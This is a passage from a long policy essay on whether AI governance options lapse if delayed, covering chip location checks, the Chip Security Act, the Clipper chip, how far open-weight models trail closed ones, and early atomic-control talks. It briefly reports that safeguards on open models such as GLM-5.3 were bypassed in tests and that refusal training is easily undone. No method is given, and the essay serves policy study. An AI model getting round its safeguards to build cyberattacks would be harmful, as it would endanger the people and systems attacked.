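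Workload verification means checking what a chip is being used for. Some of this can be done without changing the chip, because a large training run leaves traces in a data centre's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software trained on such traces identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But the operators in that research were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who disguise their work.

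Counting calculations inside the chip would give stronger evidence. The H100 already has counters that new firmware could adapt for this purpose, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. A separate processor in a sealed enclosure would be easier to protect, but it would have to inspect everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, and no one has published a study of how much that would slow the chip down.

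| Mechanism | What it does | What it needs | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal timing | Limits how far a chip can be from a known server | Software, if the chip already holds a protected key | In use in Nvidia's location tool |
| Attestation | Identifies the chip and its software | A key from the factory; firmware can extend its use | In commercial products |
| Workload checks from outside | Distinguish training from other work | Power and network records | Usable where operators cooperate |
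| Counting calculations on the chip | Measures how much training took place | Firmware for a weak version; new silicon for a strong one | Needs research |
| Operating licence | Stops or limits an unlicensed chip | New silicon for a strong version | Needs research |

Ansari argues that these mechanisms don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors use seals on the same principle. Even so, the mechanisms an arms-control treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If they began in January 2027, metering would be in place between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. If the AI Futures Project's forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 is right, new chips will come too late for that event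 even if work starts tomorrow. They could still matter if progress is slower, in which case each year of delay in starting the research would put off their deployment by a year.

Software updates avoid this long wait, but somebody has to install them. A cloud company that wants to buy more chips from Nvidia will probably agree, but a smuggler will not. A chip's failure to respond to a check can also be informative, but only if a regulator knows that the chip exists and who was supposed to have it, so IAPS suggests combining timing checks with a central chip register. For location checks, waiting therefore mostly forfeits records of who should have which chips. In the earlier model, the chance *s* that the option survives is fairly high for chips with known, cooperative owners and low for chips that have already disappeared.

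### How quickly unmarked chips become a small share

The loss from delaying a mechanism that needs new silicon can be roughly calculated. If every new chip carries the mechanism from today and the world's stock of chips grows by a factor of *g* each year, chips without it will make up 1/*g*ᵗ of the stock after *t* years.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing power had been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The number of chips grows more slowly because new chips are faster, but computing power is the better measure here because it determines what someone could train.

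| Growth in the stock per year | Unmarked share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% |

If the world's AI computing power keeps growing at its current rate, a rule that covered every chip manufacturer would reach nine-tenths of it two years after taking effect. The argument for waiting, that old chips will soon hardly matter, depends on that growth continuing. If investors lose patience and growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, old chips will still provide 44 per cent of computing power two years after the rule starts.

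Delay also increases the amount of unmarked computing power, which the percentages don't show. If today's computing power is 100 units, a rule that starts today leaves 100 units unmarked, one that starts in a year leaves 330, and one that starts in two years leaves 1,089. In each case the unmarked share falls to 9 per cent two years after the rule starts. But Barnett's worry about missing chips concerns the absolute amount, and by that measure each year's delay makes the problem 3.3 times as large. More efficient training makes it worse. Even at the low estimate of a threefold improvement a year, two years from now 100 old units could do what would take 900 today.

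Old chips eventually leave service, but this removes little unmarked computing power at first, because the stock has grown so fast that most of it is new. If every chip lasted exactly five years, 97 per cent of the unmarked computing power would still be running two years after the rule began, and 70 per cent after four years. The remaining 70 per cent would leave service during the fifth year. If owners keep old chips for longer, as they may while chips are scarce, the unmarked stock will last longer too.

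### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Even a small unmarked share can be a lot of chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tracking, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a case in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is about $37,500 per chip, and at that price $1 billion buys about 27,000 chips. A frontier training run takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips by Barnett's figures, so three months of smuggling could supply one if the buyers pooled their chips. However, the chips probably went to many buyers, and there may have been fewer than 27,000 because newer chips cost more.

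CSET says AI chips are indisputably reaching China illegally, but that the exact volume is unknown. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, traced routes through universities and South-East Asian middlemen, and examined the ownership of a chip importer worth $4.6 billion. FDD Action also cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to the CAIS Action Fund, another group that campaigns for tracking. In December 2026 he told senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

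Location checks would miss a Chinese company that rents chips in another country, because those chips are where they should be. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of its use as separate things to verify. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules on remote access that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

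An American rule also can't put a mechanism into a chip that a Chinese company designs and makes. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of new computing power came from such chips. Two years after the rule began, the share of computing power without the mechanism would be about 18 per cent instead of 9, and it would never fall below 10. For now, the American lead keeps the problem smaller than it might be. FDD Action quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, as saying that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. This comparison doesn't account for how many chips each side makes. Huawei has allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

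### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Their bill would have required advanced AI chips to carry a location check before export, starting within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence that somebody had diverted or tampered with a chip.

The chip industry objected quickly. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked a House committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements and to order a technical review first. Nvidia campaigned against the most drastic proposal, a switch for turning chips off remotely, and argued that there was no such thing as a good secret backdoor, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes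 potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The bill's text, quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, states that it should not be read to require anything that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

Later drafts were more flexible. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepted periodic audits, company certifications or timing checks run by software or firmware. An August text gave the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version with the same limit in March 2026. That version calls for reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. The same month, the industry association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

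In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that the committee's text allows "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. If the stock of computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, waiting twelve months instead of six means about 80 per cent more computing power will be in service when the rule starts.

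In November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave a different account of the industry's view. He said Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence.

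Nvidia's own product supports him, however. Its Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025 and first marketed for managing large fleets, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The tool uses data from the servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for non-US "neoclouds", which are newer companies that rent out AI chips, but it gave no start date. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, roughly the number in one very large training cluster. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Bloomberg's reporters saw the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

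*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, had reported in July that the Senate would include the bill in its annual defence bill, along with bills on chip sales and chip-making equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A scandal over Nvidia's links with China increased the pressure on Congress, and on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the addition of all three bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the negotiators needed. That day, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing. As of 5 December, negotiators had not released the final text,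 and the bill was not law.

At the growth rate Epoch estimates, the world's AI computing power has grown more than sixfold in the nineteen months since May 2025. In that time, lawmakers also learned a lot, because Nvidia built a working tool and CSET identified which methods were worth using and who should run them. Timing checks can be added through software, so Congress can still apply them to many of the chips sold in the meantime, though not to those that smugglers took in 2025.

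### The Clipper chip

The American government had once tried to build a mechanism into hardware before a technology spread. In 1992 AT&T planned to sell a device that encrypted telephone calls. Officials feared that criminals would buy it and make wiretaps useless. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced an alternative, the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed. AT&T agreed to use the chip in its device.

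The Clipper chip encrypted calls strongly but allowed the government to decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could record the call, obtain both halves of the chip's key and decrypt the call. Companies did not have to use Clipper, but the government hoped to make it the standard by buying it in quantity. Export controls also discouraged American companies from selling other strong encryption abroad.

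Nearly 50,000 people signed an electronic petition against the Clipper chip, and in a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80 per cent of Americans opposed it once they had heard what it did. Its algorithm was secret, so outside experts could not check it properly. Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the block of data that gave the government access. The receiving chip checked that the block was genuine using a checksum of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until a false one passed, usually within an hour, and then use the chip's strong encryption without giving the government access.

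The flaw embarrassed Clipper's backers, but weak demand probably mattered more. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies had spread around the world. Foreign buyers had no reason to pay for a telephone that American officials could unlock. AT&T sold few of the devices outside the government, and Clipper had been abandoned by 1996. Officials tried other schemes for holding keys, then gave up and relaxed most of the export controls in 2000.

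The officials of 1993 were right about their deadline. Encryption spread, and the government lost the chance to build in access from the start. In 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, complained that investigators often could not read what was on a phone even with a court order. Some crimes surely went unsolved as a result.

Losing the option was still probably fortunate. Online banking and shopping depend on encryption that customers and foreign companies trust, and a central store of keys would have been a very valuable target for spies. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies, including the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Clipper would also have built an 80-bit key length into the hardware, and US standards no longer accept keys that short. Export controls of the same period led companies to support deliberately weak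 encryption, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted it, fifteen years after the rules had changed.

A government that hurries to use an option before it expires may skip the public testing that would show whether the option is worth having.

AI chips differ from the Clipper chip in ways that make control easier. Nobody can download a substitute for a Blackwell chip, a few companies make nearly all of the best AI chips, and most buyers are businesses that already deal with export rules. A timing check also reveals much less than listening to a telephone call. The operating licence is the control most like Clipper, because a distant authority would hold the keys to a machine that someone else owns.

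### Surveillance, security holes and rival suppliers

How serious the risks are depends on which mechanism a government chooses. A server that locates a data centre to within 20 miles reveals little that the chip's seller didn't already know. Checks on what the chips compute could expose trade secrets, or show a government which groups were training models and on what. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) support research on such checks but warn that careless designs could extend surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. One precaution is to separate the people who run the system from those who want the data. CSET recommends that a certified third party operate the timing servers.

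The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features would make American chips less secure. Any extra code can contain mistakes, but this objection seems weak when the chip only sends a short signed reply to a trusted server, because the server gains no power over the chip. The objection is much stronger against licences that chips must renew to keep working. An attacker who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences to anyone, and one who blocked renewals could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI laboratories. The state that issues the licences could also shut them down by refusing renewals.

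That possibility is also the best reason for foreign buyers to look elsewhere. Transformer describes losing overseas customers' trust as Nvidia's main concern, and the Chinese government has objected to location checks. As long as Huawei's best chips are several times weaker, few companies outside China will switch to them because of a location check, but they might switch to avoid chips that Washington could turn off. Each such sale would give Chinese chipmakers more money to catch up and put more of the world's computing power on chips the mechanism doesn't cover.

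Location checks could also win back some business. A government that can't tell where chips go tends to restrict whole countries, as the November rules did with Malaysia and four others. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and burdened customers who had already passed background checks. He would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped those customers get approval. O'Gara and colleagues argue more generally that reliable location reports could let companies keep selling to countries that are neither allies nor adversaries.

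The case for acting soon on location is fairly good, mainly because a chip sold without a record may be impossible to find later. The long lead time for licences and on-chip metering is a reason to start research, but not yet to require either. O'Gara and colleagues want tools that governments can later choose whether to use. Published designs and prototypes would let outsiders look for flaws like the one Blaze found before anyone depends on the tools. Putting a dormant licence system into every chip would save several more years, but buyers would have to trust every future government not to switch it on.

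## Can rules for open-weight models wait until a dangerous model exists?

Anyone who downloads published model weights can easily make more copies. Unrecorded chips are hard to find, but each one an inspector finds and switches off reduces the number in use. A court could order people to delete their copies of the weights, but it wouldn't know who they all were or be able to check that they had obeyed. Barnett thinks authorities might still contain weights that a developer had shared with only a small group, though they would struggle to confirm that nobody had copied them further.

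Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the safeguards, because a developer can't screen requests or ban users on someone else's machine. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that developers are left with techniques such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, which people with the weights can often easily undo. Refusals barely slowed the institute's own testers.

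GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that they got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same simple techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does not, found that the safeguards on the previous version, GLM-5.2, also let it help develop attacks.

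When a model's weights are released, control over it is lost suddenly and permanently, because no one can recall the copies. A government that waits can also lose the chance to set a norm, such as an expectation that developers test a model for dangerous abilities and hold it back if it fails. That chance disappears gradually, as customers, developers and states come to depend on open release. Airbnb already runs its customer service agent on Qwen, an open model family from Alibaba. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials were considering making companies like Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites, because new restrictions could anger industry or Beijing. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. A new rule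 now has to overcome resistance from all these groups, though people can still tighten a norm later if they want to badly enough.

### How far open models trail

Suppose a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability. If open models trail the frontier by L months, governments have about L months before someone can release an open model with the same ability. If governments need M months after the discovery to put a working rule in place, waiting is safe only if M is less than L.

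Researchers estimate L by comparing an open model with the first closed model that did as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates from an index that combines many tests. Barry applied the method to hacking alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and yaroslavvb (2026) used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis in *How far behind is open-source AI?* The American and British institutes ran their own tests, and *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, pooled results from 17 benchmarks.

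| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability | 3.4 |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 of June 2026 | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 of June 2026 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, on models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, on two models of 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
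| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The last two rows may explain some of the spread. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so private tests probably better show how it would handle an unfamiliar job. I would not read a trend into the rest.

All these figures also show how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open one, but a government needs to know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. These two periods are equal only if progress is steady. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

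### How long a rule takes

The table below measures each statute's delay from the date someone proposed the law. This understates the delay, because the evidence that persuaded the sponsor must have come earlier.

| Rule | Clock starts | Rule applies | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021, proposal | August 2025 | 52 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025, bill | January 2027 | 22 months |
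| California SB 53 | January 2025, bill | January 2026 | 12 months |
| US framework for testing models before release | April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | August 2026 | 4 months |
| US order to Anthropic | Early June 2026, release of Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | Under 2 weeks |

The European figure slightly overstates the delay, because lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models after the original proposal. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, those duties still took 33 months. The fastest of the three statutes took a year, which is longer than any of the lags listed above. None of the three forbids publishing a dangerous model, and a law that did would surely meet more opposition and take longer.

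In the illustrative model above, with a 40 per cent risk, waiting was better than acting only if the window had at least a 62.5 per cent chance of staying open. For a rough calculation, suppose L is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 10 months. A rule that takes M months then arrives in time with probability (10 − M)/7, so waiting is better only if the government can make the rule within about 5.6 months. Only the two executive measures in the table were that quick.

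The order to Anthropic worked quickly because one company hosted the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export controls. A similar letter could stop an American developer from publishing weights if officials learned of the plan beforehand. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, so a letter sent afterward would be useless.

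The other quick measure was in effect a real trial of the test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) explains that the order let the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. Officials presented the testing framework on 4 August, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. M was therefore about four months and L between four and five, so Washington was in time by three and a half weeks.

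The White House framework made no difference to Z.ai, because it covered only American models. Even for American companies, the tests were voluntary and open models were exempt, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026).

Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up is open to dispute. Barry's lag of six to seven months would put it level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *GLM-5.3* that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model beat Fable 5 at finding security flaws, 84.5 to 83.8 on one benchmark, but was well behind at exploiting them. Fable 5 was then less than three months old. A single value of L can therefore be much larger than the lag on the one skill that matters.

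The test also assumes that officials recognise the danger as soon as a closed model has it. If recognition takes two months, only L − 2 months are left. Confidential reports on companies' internal models, like those California requires, could recover some of this time by helping officials spot the danger before release.

### How developers and governments have decided

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to release a model in stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own replica in August, only six months after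 OpenAI's announcement, using about $50,000 worth of computing power.

GPT-2 was harmless by today's standards, and many researchers at the time thought OpenAI's caution was a publicity stunt. But the false alarm did little harm, because OpenAI could end the delay whenever it liked. As in the example of the dam and the valley, only one of the choices can be reversed, since a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back one it has published.

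In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet. The agency thought the evidence was too thin to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It proposed that officials collect evidence, compare it with agreed thresholds and act if a model crossed them. This is a sensible way to keep the option of restricting models later, but it depends on acting within L months of the warning, and the agency had no power to do that. Six months after the report, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it.

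OpenAI's next big open release, gpt-oss in August 2025, came with a much better test than GPT-2 had. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues described it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed somebody would try to make the model dangerous, so they tried first, training it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its own danger threshold, but slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI released the original gpt-oss.

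Testing the altered model is the right idea, because that is what a determined user will have. But attackers can keep improving their methods for years after the company finishes testing. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although outside experts reviewed the method.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers who release a model under a free and open licence from some of the technical documentation that other developers must supply. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents.

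That threshold is a poor fit for the leading open models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 4.2 × 10²⁴, both below the threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which may have taken eleven times as much computing. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it has to notice the model first. The newer and much larger Kimi K3.1 Pro may well be above the threshold.

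Chinese developers became more cautious during 2026. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights and had selected security partners test the model first, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. In November, Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model.

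Z.ai's delay lasted two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. Two weeks is enough to find out what a model can do, but not enough for hospitals and water companies to repair their software. Even so, the delay is evidence that norms don't have to weaken as open release spreads, because Z.ai had already published many models and still moved towards caution without any known order to do so.

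### Safeguards that might survive publication

Since users can undo a model's training to refuse, some researchers have tried to keep it from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. For some of the models, they first filtered out text about biological threats, using a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and another model to check them. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

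The filtered models knew little about biological threats and did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. The team then attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defences, which developers add after the main training. Those defences have a poor record. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks during training so that a model would learn to resist them, but later that year Qi and colleagues found that modest changes to the attack could defeat the protection.

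This is the most encouraging result on open models so far, but it has limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the question, so a model that can search the web may soon find what was filtered out. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, and a state could use more. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment.

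Filtering probably works better for facts than for skills. A developer can remove the text of a recipe, but hacking is close to ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a bug already has much of what it needs to exploit one. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected.

Requiring filtering also leaves the government less time, because developers have to filter the data before training. The rule must be in force several months before the model is released. If training and testing take four months, the government has L − 4 months to write the rule. By most of the estimates above, that is a few weeks or no time at all.

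In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that a combination of safeguards, new standards and better preparation in society could make open models safer. Standards also take time to write, which is another reason to start on them early.

### What openness is worth

A rule that stopped or delayed open models would harm the companies and researchers that use them. Companies that run an open model can keep their data to themselves, and they know that nobody can change or withdraw the model once they depend on it. AISI needs open weights for some of its safety research. Open models are also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

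The June order that cut off Anthropic's customers around the world greatly strengthened the argument about independence. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the order affected even the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos. No government could have cut off someone who had a copy of GLM-5.2. Just Security points out that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a frontier model, and that many can't afford to rely entirely on expensive closed ones.

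Open models also help defenders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models for this reason. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety researcher Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

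An experiment with Firefox supports Papadatos's argument. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Users would have been exposed until they received the update, even though Mozilla had already fixed the flaws.

Defenders of openness usually ask critics to show marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method in which critics name a specific threat, then assess how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it, before estimating what the open model adds. Banning a chatbot achieves nothing if it only repeats information found in a library book. The standard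 is fair, and it would have allowed GPT-2's release.

The comparison is more worrying for GLM-5.3. Z.ai reports that it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in building an attack, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. That is a large increase in two and a half months, though the benchmark doesn't measure how many people would be harmed.

The standard can also fail gradually if each new model is compared only with the last. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5 per cent. Each increase looks marginal, but together they raise the risk by 63 per cent. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point, or with an absolute threshold as OpenAI did through o3, avoids this problem.

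None of these benefits requires a full exemption from safety rules. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. Delaying a release by a few weeks for testing would do little harm to the hospital or the startup, which would still get the model. It would do more harm to a small developer that can't afford the tests, so somebody else would have to pay for the testing.

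### When the developer is in another country

The best open models of 2026 have mostly come from China. If the United States banned its own companies from publishing strong models, Chinese models such as GLM and Kimi would still be available, and Just Security expects that users would switch to them. An American rule would therefore protect Americans only from the dangers of American models, which currently account for the smaller share of the danger from open models.

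Governments can keep foreign models out of public contracts, penalise companies that host them, or put their developers on a trade blacklist. As of October, the United States had not blacklisted any Chinese developer of open models over claims that it had copied American ones, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. These measures work on businesses with something to lose, so they may persuade a developer to behave before it publishes a model, but they can't stop a criminal who already has the file. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to Cornelißen, which is too much for an ordinary laptop, but a criminal could still run it on a rented server.

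Another approach is to make L longer, for example by hindering distillation. Distillation means training a new model on a stronger model's answers, and it is one way to catch up with a closed model. Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill Claude, and Zhou describes the countermeasures Anthropic introduced in October. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months such measures add. If they added three, they would help meet the test as much as cutting three months from the legislative process, and they don't require any foreign government's consent.

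Chinese developers may also have their own reasons for restraint. Chinese banks and hospitals run vulnerable software too, and a company that wants foreign customers would not want a reputation for helping hackers. Some developers already keep strong models closed, presumably to earn money from them. For example, Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's servers. But companies can abandon voluntary restraint, and Z.ai's two weeks are a small concession.

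Governments can shorten M, at least for domestic developers, by writing the procedure before a dangerous model exists. A legislature could decide now who tests open models, what result triggers a delay and how long the delay may last, without restricting any model that exists today. This would be an if-then commitment with legal force. M would then be the few weeks needed to run the tests and send a letter. If the legislature waited for a dangerous model before writing the procedure, M would be a year or more, and the figures above suggest that open models are unlikely to take that long to catch up.

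For foreign models, the lag mainly provides time to prepare. By Anthropic's count, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable open models arrived. But the lag helps only defenders who get early access. Nextgov reports that the rollout within the US government was rocky, and that a key cybersecurity agency, an obvious candidate for access, was among those that had trouble.

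## International control of atomic energy, 1944–1949: whether an early deal was possible

An American rule could not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3. A government needs an agreement with a rival state to limit a danger that the rival can also produce. While the United States was developing the atomic bomb, several scientists and officials warned that the chance of an agreement with the Soviet Union would not last, and urged an early approach. The United States presented no detailed plan until June 1946, the talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Waiting may have forfeited the chance of a deal, but only if Stalin would ever have accepted one.

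### Warnings before Hiroshima

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the Anglo-American bomb project after escaping occupied Denmark in 1943. He raised his concerns with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt in August. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his July 1944 memorandum, in which he warned that without timely agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He wanted the two governments to tell the Soviet Union, still their ally, about the project and to start discussing control before anyone used a bomb. He said little at first about how control would work.

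Bohr persuaded neither Roosevelt nor Churchill. According to Hillsdale College, Churchill allegedly told him that the new bomb would just be bigger than existing ones. In September 1944, the two leaders rejected the idea in the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* and ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking secrets to the Russians.

Later that month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, wrote a memorandum for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They thought the Soviets could build a bomb in three or four years. To prevent a race, they proposed that all countries share their scientific findings and let international inspectors into laboratories, factories and military sites. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

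In June 1945, scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of a bomb. The scientists opposed a surprise attack whether or not a treaty was achievable, since it could destroy the trust a treaty needed. Even if no treaty was possible, they argued, the United States should keep rivals uncertain for as long as possible, because they would enter the race more reluctantly without proof that the bomb worked.

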